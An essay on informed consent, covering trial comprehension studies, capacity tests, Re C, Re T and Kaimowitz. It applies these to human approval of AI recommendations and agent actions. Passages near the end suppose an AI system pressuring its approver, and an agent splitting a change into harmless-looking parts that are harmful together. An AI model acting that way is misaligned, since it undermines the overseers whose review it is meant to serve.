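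The psychiatrist Scott Kim found that most people who join trials want to get better, particularly when they have no other treatment left, but that this did not stop them from understanding randomization (Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*). This is a good reason not to treat hope as evidence of confusion. But it doesn't explain away the woman who decided that random assignment did not apply to her, because her interviewer had asked about her own medication, not her motives.

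Researchers also disagree about what to count as a misunderstanding. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* proposes counting only failures to understand the scientific purpose of research, not exaggerated hopes of benefit. By that definition, the most relevant figure from the 2012 study is the 15 percent who misunderstood the purpose of the research, rather than the headline figure of one half.

Overestimating the chance of benefit is called therapeutic misestimation, and explanation does not always correct it. A team at the Institute of Cancer Research and the Royal Marsden hospital in London questioned cancer patients referred for phase I trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, which mainly look for safe doses. Before talking to a clinician about the trial, 42.7 percent expected their tumours to shrink, and afterwards 46.8 percent did, according to CancerNetwork's *Realities of Phase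 I Clinical Trials May Not Match Patient Expectations*. The increase is small and may mean nothing, but the consultation clearly did not lower expectations. Such trials are normally open only to patients for whom other treatments no longer work, according to the Institute of Cancer Research's *Cancer patients’ optimism exceeds what phase I trials can deliver* (2016).

Researchers cause some of the confusion. Appelbaum noted that they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names such as MIRACL and BEST. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a 2023 review by Liu, Lu and colleagues, cites a survey of 170 trial participants at one Beijing hospital. Of these, 91.2 percent mistook the trial for standard treatment, 80 percent believed that trial drugs would not cause severe side effects, and more than half said their doctors had offered no alternative to the trial. The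 review also describes investigators who exaggerated the likely benefits or blurred the line between trial and treatment to make patients more willing. Patients who believe such claims are misinformed even if they understand everything they are told. The review covers only six publications, four of them based on literature and the writers' own experience, so it is not evidence of how common these practices are.

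### What trial subjects understand

Participants can misunderstand a trial in ways other than the therapeutic misconception. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what trial participants, or the parents of child participants, understood. The table gives the average understanding of each element, with the range that probably contains the true average.

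| What participants understood | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
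| Their information was confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Tam and colleagues use "therapeutic misconception" to mean not knowing that success is uncertain, so their finding that 62.4 percent of participants did not have it is not comparable with Appelbaum's figures.

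Understanding varies widely around these averages. *The reality of informed consent*, a review of patient comprehension, reports that the share of participants who knew that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6 to 96 percent across studies. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 percent of urban participants knew this, but only 21 percent of rural participants did. Tam and colleagues also found lower understanding of voluntariness, withdrawal and randomization in low-income countries. They suggest that some patients there may not dare to refuse or leave because they fear their doctor's disapproval, in which case a better leaflet would not help much.

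The method of asking also affects the results. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on questions about the study's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw than those who chose answers from a list. Tam and colleagues think the lists overestimate understanding, since a person can recognize a right answer without being able to produce it. On the other hand, many studies tested people months or years after they had consented, and the later the test, the fewer could name a risk. Some had probably understood when they consented and forgotten since, which does not make their consent any worse.

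Most discouragingly, Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over thirty years. They suggest that trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or understanding may have reached its limit. Their analysis may also have been too weak to detect an improvement.

An updated meta-analysis, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows no sign of progress either. It found that 39.4 percent of participants understood randomization and only 4.8 percent understood placebos. Understanding of placebos is unlikely to have fallen from about half of participants to one in twenty. More likely, the two reviews combined different studies or combined them differently, so the 4.8 percent figure should carry little weight. Both reviews found that placebos and randomization were the least understood.

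### What improves understanding

In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve research subjects' understanding. Videos and computer programs raised understanding significantly in only 3 of 12 trials, and improved consent forms did so in 6 of 15. Longer conversations with a member of the research team or a neutral educator did better, with significant gains in 3 of 5 trials and gains just short of significance in the other two. Quizzes with feedback helped in all 5 trials that tested them, but Flory and Emanuel suspected that subjects had memorized the answers. A later meta-analysis, which Tam and colleagues cite, found that longer discussions and improved forms increased understanding, while multimedia did not.

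In teach-back, the doctor checks the patient's understanding by asking her to explain the plan in her own words, then corrects any mistakes and asks again. A surgeon who did this would discover before operating that the woman with gallstones expected to keep her gallbladder. The measured gains can be small, however. When Aaron Fink and colleagues (2010) tested a version of teach-back with surgical patients at American veterans' hospitals, average comprehension scores were about 71 percent with it and 68 percent without it.

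*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) tested a method aimed specifically at the therapeutic misconception, unlike the previous methods. The researchers asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial for their own condition. Half first watched a 12-minute narrated slideshow on why trials use chance, blinding and fixed doses, and why none of this is for the participants' benefit. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the patients who saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9. (The abstract gives the first figure as 26.4, but the six-point difference analysed in the paper fits 24.9.) The six-point difference is roughly half a standard deviation, or two or three of the ten answers changing from wrong to right. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 10 points, so the true effect could be slight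 or large.

The slideshow explained the reasons for the rules before patients heard about any particular trial. Christopher and colleagues think patients otherwise fit each new fact into what they already believe about doctors. General knowledge about trials does not seem to be enough to prevent this. In a survey of people with Parkinson's disease, knowledge about trials did not correlate with how strongly they held the misconception (*Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception*).

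Researchers had worried that patients who understood trials properly would refuse to join them. In the experiment by Christopher and colleagues, 52.4 percent of those who saw the slideshow were willing to join, compared with 56.3 percent of those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real drop. Willing and unwilling patients also had almost identical misconception scores. In a lawsuit, these results would weaken a patient's claim that a better explanation would have changed her mind. However, the trial was hypothetical, and people may think harder about a real one.

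Judging by the slideshow, it may help to explain to approvers how an AI system produces its recommendations before showing them any. A clerk who knows that the system never receives an applicant's explanation for a missed payment may read its refusals differently. Her employer should also ask her to explain a refusal in her own words, because a multiple-choice test would probably overstate her understanding.

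### How much a person must understand

If a third or a half of trial subjects misunderstand something important, it matters whether their consent was valid. Philosophers disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about what consent is for.

For Faden and Beauchamp, a person autonomously authorizes something only if she substantially understands it, including the material facts. On their view, the woman who thought doctors would pick her drug authorized treatment, but probably not the experiment the researchers ran. Many of the consents in these studies would fail for the same reason, even where the hospital's rules treated them as effective.

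This view does not require a research subject to get every number right. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Sam Horng and Christine Grady's distinction between therapeutic misconception and misestimation. They regard the misconception as always ethically problematic, because the subject is wrong about what kind of thing she has joined. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on the person. Badly underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips might matter little to some people, but it is a serious mistake for a professional violinist, especially if a standard treatment would have spared her the risk.

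In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that people need not understand everything researchers must tell them, because the requirements to disclose and to understand have different grounds. Researchers must disclose a good deal because they would wrongly control the subject's decision by hiding facts. The subject needs to understand much less, roughly that she is being asked for permission, that she may refuse, and what she is permitting. On this view, researchers may sometimes enrol a willing person who has not understood everything they were obliged to tell her.

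This explains a kind of case that Faden and Beauchamp's view handles awkwardly. Suppose a man listens to an honest account of a trial's risks, understands little of it and says yes because he wants to help medical research. It would be odd to say that the researchers wronged him as they would have by lying to him. But the argument doesn't settle how to describe what he is permitting. He need not understand randomization if he is permitting a doctor to give him one of two pills, but perhaps he must if he is permitting an experiment on himself.

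Even this lower standard would exclude many people, because on any of these views someone who does not know she can refuse has not given permission. A quarter of the participants in the reviewed studies did not understand that taking part was voluntary, and in the Malian villages most did not.

In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), Onora O'Neill points out that people always consent to something under a description, and no description is complete. Consent therefore can't be fully specific, however long the form is. She thinks consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. In her view, patients should get an honest account of manageable length, be able to ask for more, and be able to change their minds. By this standard, a subject who can't explain what a placebo is may still have given adequate consent, but the Chinese patients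 did not, because their doctors exaggerated the benefits.

O'Neill seems right, as do Millum and Bromwich, that honest researchers do not wrong a person every time she fails to understand a point. But since the clerk's approval is meant to protect the applicant, Faden and Beauchamp's demand for substantial understanding better fits the clerk's job. The clerk also needs to understand different things than a patient does, such as where the system's figures came from.

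### Chatbots that explain operations

Longer conversations help patients understand, but surgeons have little time for them. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which nearly half spent ten minutes or less on their consent discussions. Many hospitals leave the conversation to junior doctors, who often know too little about the operation. A chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, could answer a patient's questions for as long as she liked, in her own language, and keep a record of the conversation.

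Early trials of such tools reported good patient engagement and satisfaction, with some evidence of better understanding. In one trial, patients completed the consent process 11 days faster than with humans alone. But a language model can produce false statements that sound confident, so a clinician still has to check the information it gave the patient, which uses up some of the time saved.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* reports an experiment on how the British public would view consent obtained by an AI app. The researchers showed 376 adults the same transcript, in which a patient, Robin, asks about having a gallbladder removed and then signs the consent form. They told some participants that Robin was talking to the surgeon, some that it was a junior doctor, and some that it was an app called Consent-GPT. In every version, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

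About 98 percent of participants agreed that Robin's consent was valid when the surgeon had obtained it, 96 percent when the junior doctor had, and 88 percent when the app had. Asked to imagine themselves as Robin, 97 percent would have been satisfied with the experience with the surgeon, but only 60 percent with the app. One participant thought that a doctor in the room might have noticed signs that Robin had more to ask.

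The setting varied as well as the speaker. Robin had ten minutes with the humans on the morning of the operation, but two weeks' access to the app. The extra time should have improved the consent, so the app's lower ratings probably reflect distrust of the machine, though some people may have preferred to talk face to face.

Public opinion is also a weak test of validity. Earlier research cited in the paper found that laypeople often care more about whether a person is capable of deciding than about whether her decision is informed. Robin was fictional, so the experiment could not measure what Robin had understood. The participants did care about disclosure. They were far more inclined to think that Robin could justifiably sue when they imagined a complication that nobody had mentioned beforehand, whoever had done the explaining.

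The app in this experiment explained an operation that Robin already wanted. A harder case is a system that recommends the operation and then explains it. If it leaves out how well patients often do when they wait, the patient may understand every word and still have a false picture of her choice. Teach-back would not reveal the problem if the same system ran it, because the system would compare her answers with its own account.

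Surgeons are already in this position, since they usually explain the operations they recommend. But a patient can ask her family doctor or get a second opinion, and neither doctor relies only on the surgeon's account of her case. A clerk who asks an AI system why it recommends refusing credit may have no other source of information unless her employer gives her the application and time to read it.

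The study of 44 trials suggests how to test understanding in such cases. Grisso notes that the protocol, the consent form and what researchers told subjects aloud often disagreed, so the team chose the consent form as the standard and scored every interview against it. An employer who wants to know whether approvers understand an AI system's recommendations needs a similar standard, written by someone other than the system.

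## Capacity: the MacArthur study and the Mental Capacity Act

Some patients misunderstand a treatment because nobody explained it well. Others cannot understand it however well the doctor explains it, or cannot use what they understand. The law may let someone else decide for patients who lack these abilities. Since this takes away a person's say over her own body, courts and researchers have tried to work out which abilities a person needs to make a decision.

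### Four abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum sorted the legal standards for capacity into four abilities. American courts may look for one or more of these, depending on the state.

Understanding is the ability to grasp what the doctor explains. Appreciation is the ability to see that the explanation applies to oneself. A woman who can describe gallstones accurately but insists she has none, even though her scan shows them, understands the information without appreciating it. Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in terms of what one wants. Expressing a choice means settling on an option and communicating it, which a patient cannot do if she keeps switching between yes and no.

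*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) measured these abilities in hospital patients: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. Most had been admitted only a few days earlier. The researchers matched each patient with someone from the community of the same sex and race and similar age, education and occupation, who had never been in hospital for a mental disorder or heart trouble.

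An interviewer tested understanding by presenting five paragraphs about the patient's disorder and its treatments and asking her to put them in her own words. The interviewer then went through the paragraphs again, one at a time. The appreciation test asked whether the patient accepted that she was ill and that treatment might help. Doubting a treatment counted against her only if she held rigidly to her view after hypothetical questions designed to remove her reason for it. The reasoning test asked her to choose between three treatments for a fictional person with her disorder and explain the choice. Scorers noted whether she asked for more information, considered consequences and compared the options. Further tasks tested her logic and her grasp of probabilities.

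The table shows the percentage of each group with impaired scores. For understanding and reasoning, Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-off so low that fewer than 5 percent of any community group fell below it. The community groups did not take the appreciation test, because they had no disorder to acknowledge.

| Impaired ability | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
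| Understanding | 28.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Appreciation | 22.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | not tested |
| At least one of these | 52 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

One of the heart disease figures must be wrong, because the three separate rates add up to less than 10 percent. Only 5 percent of all participants failed to express a choice, and patients with schizophrenia did better on this measure than the people matched to them.

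About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia passed any given test, so a diagnosis does not show that a person is unable to decide. But barely half passed all three. Different patients failed different tests, most clearly in the depression group, where the percentages correspond to 23 impaired scores among 22 patients, so only one of them can have failed two tests.

The most likely explanation is that appreciation can fail for reasons that leave the other abilities intact. Among patients who saw no value in treatment, those with schizophrenia most often believed it was meant to harm them, and those with depression most often believed they were too sick for anything to help. Someone can hold either belief and still repeat a doctor's explanation accurately. Poor understanding in patients with schizophrenia, by contrast, was associated with disorganized thinking.

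The companion paper *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions* found that the legal standards do not form the hierarchy some writers had suggested, in which anyone who met the strictest would also meet the rest. Many patients who would fail a test of appreciation will therefore pass in a court that tests only understanding, and others will do the reverse.

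The cut-offs behind these figures mark unusually low scores, not the point at which a judge would find someone legally incompetent. The figures probably also understate how common serious impairment is among such patients, because doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed ones.

Grisso and Appelbaum draw attention to impaired patients who consent to treatment. Doctors tend to question a patient's competence only when she refuses, and about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients do. The study found impairment in a much larger share, so most impaired patients must be consenting without anyone checking whether they can decide. A bank makes the same mistake if it asks its clerk to justify her decision only when she overrules the AI system.

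### The Mental Capacity Act

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. She needs to retain it only for a short time, and she counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures.

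The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a "functional" test because it assesses how the person decides. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, which can be temporary.

Several principles limit the use of the test. The law presumes that people aged 16 and over have capacity, so anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. The judgment in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) sets out further principles. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision, or from a person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour. People must first receive all practicable help to make the decision. If they still cannot make it, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests.

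Capacity is also specific to the decision. A man with dementia may be unable to choose between pension funds but still able to decide whether to have a tooth out.

### The man who refused an amputation

The test owes much to *Re C*, a High Court case about C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his right foot. A surgeon thought C would soon die without a below-knee amputation, and put his chance of surviving without one at 15 percent at best. C refused the operation, saying he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

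*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, describes what happened next. The surgeon booked the operation anyway, hoping that C would change his mind, but then made clear that he would not operate without consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which averted the immediate danger. When the hospital refused to promise never to amputate, C asked the court to forbid it.

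C had grandiose delusions. *Capacity* (Wheeler, 2023), an article for hospital staff, reports that he believed he had had an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. He was confident that God and the good doctors and nurses would bring him through, though at some stage he accepted that keeping the leg might kill him. He did not think the authorities had caused the gangrene. An outside psychiatrist could not tell whether his optimism came from his illness or from ordinary conviction.

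Mr Justice Thorpe divided the making of a decision into three stages, which The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) lists as comprehending and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to arrive at a choice. He held that C had managed all three, believing the information "in his own way", and he barred the hospital from amputating then or later without C's written consent. C seems to have lived for at least another ten years and died of heart disease. (His survival doesn't show that he had capacity, any more than his death would have shown that he lacked it.)

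Thorpe's second stage resembles appreciation. Wheeler points out that the Act dropped this stage and instead requires that a person be able to use the information. The change may matter less than it seems, because a patient who cannot believe that her foot is infected can hardly use that fact to decide what to do. However, the Act's wording makes it a little harder to treat simple disagreement with a doctor as incapacity.

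C's own psychiatrist had testified that he was incapable of deciding. Thorpe rejected her evidence partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity. Her mistake raises the question of whether the danger of a choice should affect the test at all.

### Should riskier choices require more ability?

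The ability to make decisions comes in degrees, but a patient either gets to decide or does not, so the law needs a threshold. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp argue that where to set it is a moral choice. Raising the threshold protects more patients from their own mistakes but lets fewer of them decide for themselves.

On the sliding-scale view, the threshold for capacity rises with the stakes of the decision. A US presidential commission on medical ethics proposed such a scale in the early 1980s, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote its best-known defence. They argued that a test of capacity must balance respect for the patient's choice against protecting her from harm, and that protection should weigh more when the likely harm is greater. A patient with mild dementia might then have the capacity to refuse a vitamin injection but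 not an antibiotic that would save her life.

English judges had adopted a version of the scale before *Re C*. In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, Lord Donaldson told doctors to ask whether a patient's capacity was "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". Thorpe relied on Lord Donaldson's principles in *Re C*, so C must have met the standard for a refusal that could kill him.

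The scale implies, oddly, that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin endorsed this for children. He argued that if a treatment offers a child a large benefit at little risk, adults should be readier to honour her consent than her refusal.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that the scale lets others override choices they dislike. A doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish will also think it dangerous, so she can raise the standard until the patient fails it. She can then report that he lacks capacity instead of admitting that she disagrees with him. C's psychiatrist shows how easily even a doctor acting in good faith could do this.

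Wicclair's objection seems right about patients. Some dangerous choices require more ability because they are complicated, but others, such as the choice between losing a leg and probably dying, are not hard to understand. A court can respond to the danger by requiring better evidence that the patient has the ordinary abilities, without requiring greater ones.

The objection is much weaker against a sliding scale for approvers, because a clerk has no right to be wrong about an applicant. Her employer can reasonably require more skill to approve a business loan than to approve a small overdraft. It can also require more skill to approve an AI agent's irreversible action than to stop it, since someone else can usually approve the action later.

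### Deciding with help

Article 12 of the UN disability convention requires support for people who need help to exercise legal capacity, which is the law's recognition of a person's decisions as her own. The UN committee that interprets the convention rejects mental incapacity as a reason to deny anyone legal capacity. The Mental Capacity Act also requires others to help a person decide, but it allows someone else to decide for her if the help fails.

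A helper can make a decision possible and also steer it. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, examines possible legal tests for when the steering has gone too far. The UN committee's definition of undue influence covers support that involves fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation. It would not cover a kind and honest mother whose disabled son agrees with everything she thinks.

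In one English case, a young man with cerebral palsy had to decide whether to accept a place in residential rehabilitation, which his mother strongly opposed. She told an assessor "we are one opinion". An expert thought the relationship stopped him from weighing the decision, because he could not conceive of living apart from her. The court avoided ruling on whether another person's influence could take away capacity, and found that he lacked capacity because of a brain injury.

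Organizations that advise supporters disagree about how much influence is acceptable. Scope, a disability organization in Victoria, Australia, tells support workers to stay neutral and to find someone else if they cannot. People First, a Scottish advocacy organization, holds that good support will challenge a person but never take away her right to decide. Under its framework, influence is undue when it makes her act differently than she would of her own free will, and bad advice or withheld information can do this as much as a threat.

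The People First approach is closer to what most people want from a friend when they face a serious decision. Craigie discusses a case study from another Scottish body, in which a young woman with a mild learning disability is about to spend money she needs for bills on several large tattoos. Her new friends say she can stay in the group only if she gets them. The recommended help is to explain her options and give her time to think. A People First supporter could also ask whether she wants friends who set such conditions. But a supporter who is allowed to challenge her could also wear her down, and "free will" is a vague standard for distinguishing challenging her from wearing her down.

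Craigie's own proposal, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, is to call support undue when it limits the person's ability to respond to the options as they already were, or limits discussion of them. A supporter may point out that the tattoos cost two months' rent, or help the woman imagine how she will feel about them in ten years. He may not offer her a treat for saying no, or make her feel that she would be letting him down. Even an uninvited "if I were you" could count as undue. Craigie acknowledges that this test might make it too easy to set decisions aside.

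She also considers borrowing the approach of English property law. Under *Etridge*, a court can infer undue influence from a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation. Supporters nearly always have such a relationship with the people they help. But if only harmful decisions called for explanation, disabled people would find it harder to take risks, and a supporter could push someone into a sensible but unwanted choice.

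An AI system that explains its own proposal is also a helper. Under Craigie's test, the system could describe what a command will delete and answer questions about it, but telling the approver that she is holding up her colleagues would add pressure unrelated to the files. Article 12 also requires support to be free of conflicts of interest. A vendor whose product both makes proposals and helps people judge them would have trouble meeting that condition.

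### When the proposal is too complex

Even with help, a person may be unable to understand some decisions well enough to make them. Suppose an AI agent asks an experienced programmer to approve a change to forty connected programs, and she cannot work out what the change will do, however well the agent explains it. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a task, and note that some patients can understand simple procedures but not technologically complicated ones. By that definition, she is not competent to judge this change, though she may be competent to judge almost everything else in her job.

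Under the Mental Capacity Act, she would have capacity. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for the public, explains that everyone has trouble with decisions sometimes, but that the Act concerns people who cannot decide because of how their mind or brain works, for example through illness, disability, drugs or alcohol. The programmer's mind is working normally. (Tiredness may reduce her ability as well, but a rested programmer could be just as lost.)

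This gap is mostly tolerable in medicine because a patient does not have to judge the surgeon's technique. She needs to know what the operation is likely to do to her. The surgeon can usually explain that simply, and he remains responsible for operating properly. The programmer is supposed to catch technical errors before approving a change, so a simple account of what the change is meant to achieve is not enough.

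Dropping the impairment requirement would not solve the problem. When a patient lacks capacity, someone more able decides for her. But if the programmer cannot judge the change, perhaps none of her colleagues can either, and handing the decision back to the agent would defeat the purpose of asking the programmer. A sliding scale would also fail, because it would only raise a threshold that nobody can reach.

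The doctrine has no settled answer to this, but the MacArthur study suggests one approach. Every group understood the treatment information better when the interviewer went through it one paragraph at a time, although they were also hearing it for the second time. The agent could likewise divide its change into parts small enough to check. This would fail if the parts were harmless separately but harmful together. The programmer's employer would then have to find a reviewer who could judge the whole change, or stop the agent from making changes of that kind.

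## Voluntariness in medicine: Re T and Kaimowitz

A patient can understand an operation, have the capacity to decide about it, and still give an answer that is really someone else's. In *Re T*, English judges examined how a woman's mother had influenced her refusal of a blood transfusion. In *Kaimowitz*, Michigan judges examined how seventeen years in a locked hospital had affected a man who had agreed to brain surgery.

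### A refusal nobody had asked for

Miss T was about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a car accident on 1 July 1992. By the weekend she was in hospital with pneumonia, in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her parents had separated when she was three. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness who believed blood transfusions were sinful, and her father rejected the faith. T had never joined it, though she told a nurse she still held some of its beliefs.

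On Sunday afternoon T spent time alone with her mother. When a nurse came in, T said that she did not want a blood transfusion, although nobody had suggested that she needed one. That night she went into labour, went to the maternity unit by ambulance with her mother, and refused blood again. She asked a doctor whether he could use other things, "like sugar solutions". He said that he could, though they carried oxygen less well, and assured her that patients rarely needed blood after a caesarean. A midwife then gave her a refusal form, which T signed without anyone reading it to her or explaining that she might die without blood.

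The baby was stillborn, and T was soon unconscious on a ventilator. Her father and boyfriend went to a judge, Mr Justice Ward, who authorized a transfusion in the middle of the night. After a full hearing, he found that T had capacity when she refused blood, and that her mother had influenced her without destroying her will. But he held that her refusal did not cover the emergency, because hospital staff had given her false reassurance about the need for blood and the alternatives. Her father had also testified that she would take blood rather than die.

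In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's order. Lord Donaldson used the case to advise doctors on outside influence. He accepted that other people may persuade a patient as strongly as they like, so long as the decision remains the patient's own. He said doctors should ask whether the patient means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself.

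Lord Donaldson thought the strength of the patient's will and her relationship with the persuader could also be crucial. People who are exhausted, in pain or depressed are less able to resist persuasion. Parents and spouses can have unusual power over a patient, and religious arguments carry more force when they come from someone close to her.

Both answers counted against T's refusal. Lord Donaldson saw "abundant evidence" that her mother's influence had invalidated it, and that T had been in no state to decide anyway. But he was content to dismiss the appeal on Ward's narrower ground, because appeal courts are slow to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss was more critical of Ward, and thought he had overestimated how much pressure it takes to control someone as ill as T.

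The third judge, Lord Justice Staughton, gave a circular definition of undue influence. He said that it must lead the patient away from her own wishes "to an extent that the law regards as undue", and admitted that he had no more precise test. With Lord Donaldson's questions, a doctor at least knows what to look for, but they could not reveal what had happened between T and her mother, who never gave evidence. Staughton and Butler-Sloss declined to apply the property cases, in which a court can sometimes presume undue influence. Butler-Sloss relied on the timing of T's two refusals.

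The inference is plausible, but the judges applied it only to influence towards refusing blood. T's father opposed the faith and had also been at her bedside. If she had asked for blood after an hour alone with him, it is hard to imagine anyone going to court. Lord Donaldson treated refusals differently because he held that doubts should be resolved in favour of preserving life. That rule is sensible when a mistake could be fatal, but it would be just as sensible if both parents had influenced her equally.

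A close relationship is also weak evidence of control. Osamor and Grady cite a study in which 61 percent of Nigerian women said their husbands or partners made their healthcare decisions, a third said they decided jointly, and 6 percent decided alone. A woman who reports a joint decision may only be doing what her husband told her. Or she may prefer to decide with him because they can share the blame if things go badly. Lord Donaldson allowed for this by treating a close relationship as "no more" than a warning that someone might have overborne the patient's will.

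According to The Independent, the barrister for the health authorities argued that a hospital had no duty to inquire into a signed refusal once its doctors had judged the patient to be of sound mind. Lord Donaldson held that doctors must consider whether the decision is really the patient's own. He observed that refusal forms mainly protect hospitals from lawsuits, and don't do even that if the patient does not understand them. A bank makes much the same argument as the health authorities when it keeps a record of its clerk's clicks as proof that she reviewed each credit refusal.

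### Pressure on a healthy man

Ten years later, in *U v Centre for Reproductive Medicine*, the pressure came from the people providing the treatment. A man had stored sperm at a fertility clinic and agreed in writing that his wife could use it if he died. The clinic's staff disliked this and asked him to change the form, which he did. He then died unexpectedly, and his widow argued that the change was invalid.

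Butler-Sloss, by then head of the Family Division, heard the case, and *Re T* was the main precedent. She accepted that staff had put pressure on the man, but not that they had overborne his will. He was intelligent, educated and in good health. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in 2002, so his withdrawal of consent stood and his widow could not use the sperm.

U and T differed greatly in strength of will. Their relationships with the people who influenced them were more alike than the result suggests, because a couple who want a child depend heavily on their clinic. A clear-headed man might well give way on a form to stay on good terms with the staff. He would have decided for himself, but in response to the clinic's power over him and not to any reason for destroying the sperm. Lord Donaldson's test identifies people who can no longer think for themselves, but it tends to miss people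 who give in because they have thought clearly about what might happen if they refuse.

### A setting that undermines consent

The judges in *Kaimowitz* were concerned with that kind of consequence. In 1955 a Michigan court had committed a man known as John Doe to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was accused of murdering and raping a student nurse but never stood trial. In 1972 two doctors, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned a study of uncontrollable aggression. They wanted to compare a drug that acts on male hormones with surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. They hoped for 24 subjects but found only one suitable candidate for the surgery, Doe.

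The safeguards were good on paper. Doe signed a detailed consent form that mentioned the risk of paralysis and death. His parents signed too, though they later said they had agreed only to the insertion of electrodes. One committee reviewed the science and another reviewed his consent, and both approved. Shortly before the operation, a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, alerted a newspaper and sued. The state withdrew its funding and the doctors dropped the project, but the court continued the case because someone could revive the experiment.

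The Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a patient in Doe's position could not meet any of these conditions for experimental psychosurgery. Life in an institution had weakened his ability to decide, since staff had made nearly all his decisions. His consent could not be knowing because nobody knew the risks of the surgery. It could not be voluntary because his release might depend on pleasing the people who asked him to consent.

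The third finding did not depend on anyone having threatened Doe. The judges described the hospital as "inherently coercive" even where staff put no direct pressure on a patient. Staff controlled everything Doe had, down to whether he could keep a lamp in his room or picnic with his family on the grounds. He testified that he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative. Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who also testified, preferred to speak of a pressure to accede, because "coercion" implies that somebody means to coerce.

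*Re T* and *Kaimowitz* therefore address different problems. Lord Donaldson's questions concern one persuader and one patient, and a different patient might have resisted the same mother. The Michigan judges asked whether anyone detained in such a hospital could give consent that others could rely on. The remedies also differ. A doctor who suspects a relative of pressuring a patient can speak to the patient alone, but this would not have helped Doe, because he would still have been locked up.

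The strongest evidence for the court's view is in a footnote. In January 1973, while Doe was waiting for the operation, a member of the committee that reviewed his consent asked whether he would want psychosurgery if he were not confined. He said yes, if tests showed that it would help. He denied that the surgery was a way to obtain his release, but called it "a step". The court later ruled that his detention was unconstitutional and freed him, and he then withdrew his consent. (Freedom may not have been the only reason. By that time he had also been through a trial full of testimony about how dangerous and unproven the surgery was.)

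The defendants pointed out that thirteen other patients at the hospital had written a letter saying they did not want the surgery. If they could refuse, perhaps Doe could have too. The judges called the letter irrelevant, since nobody had shown how it came about or that doctors had ever sought the men's consent. They dismissed it too quickly, because it does suggest that the pressure could be resisted. But people differ in how much pressure they can resist, so the letter does not show that Doe consented freely.

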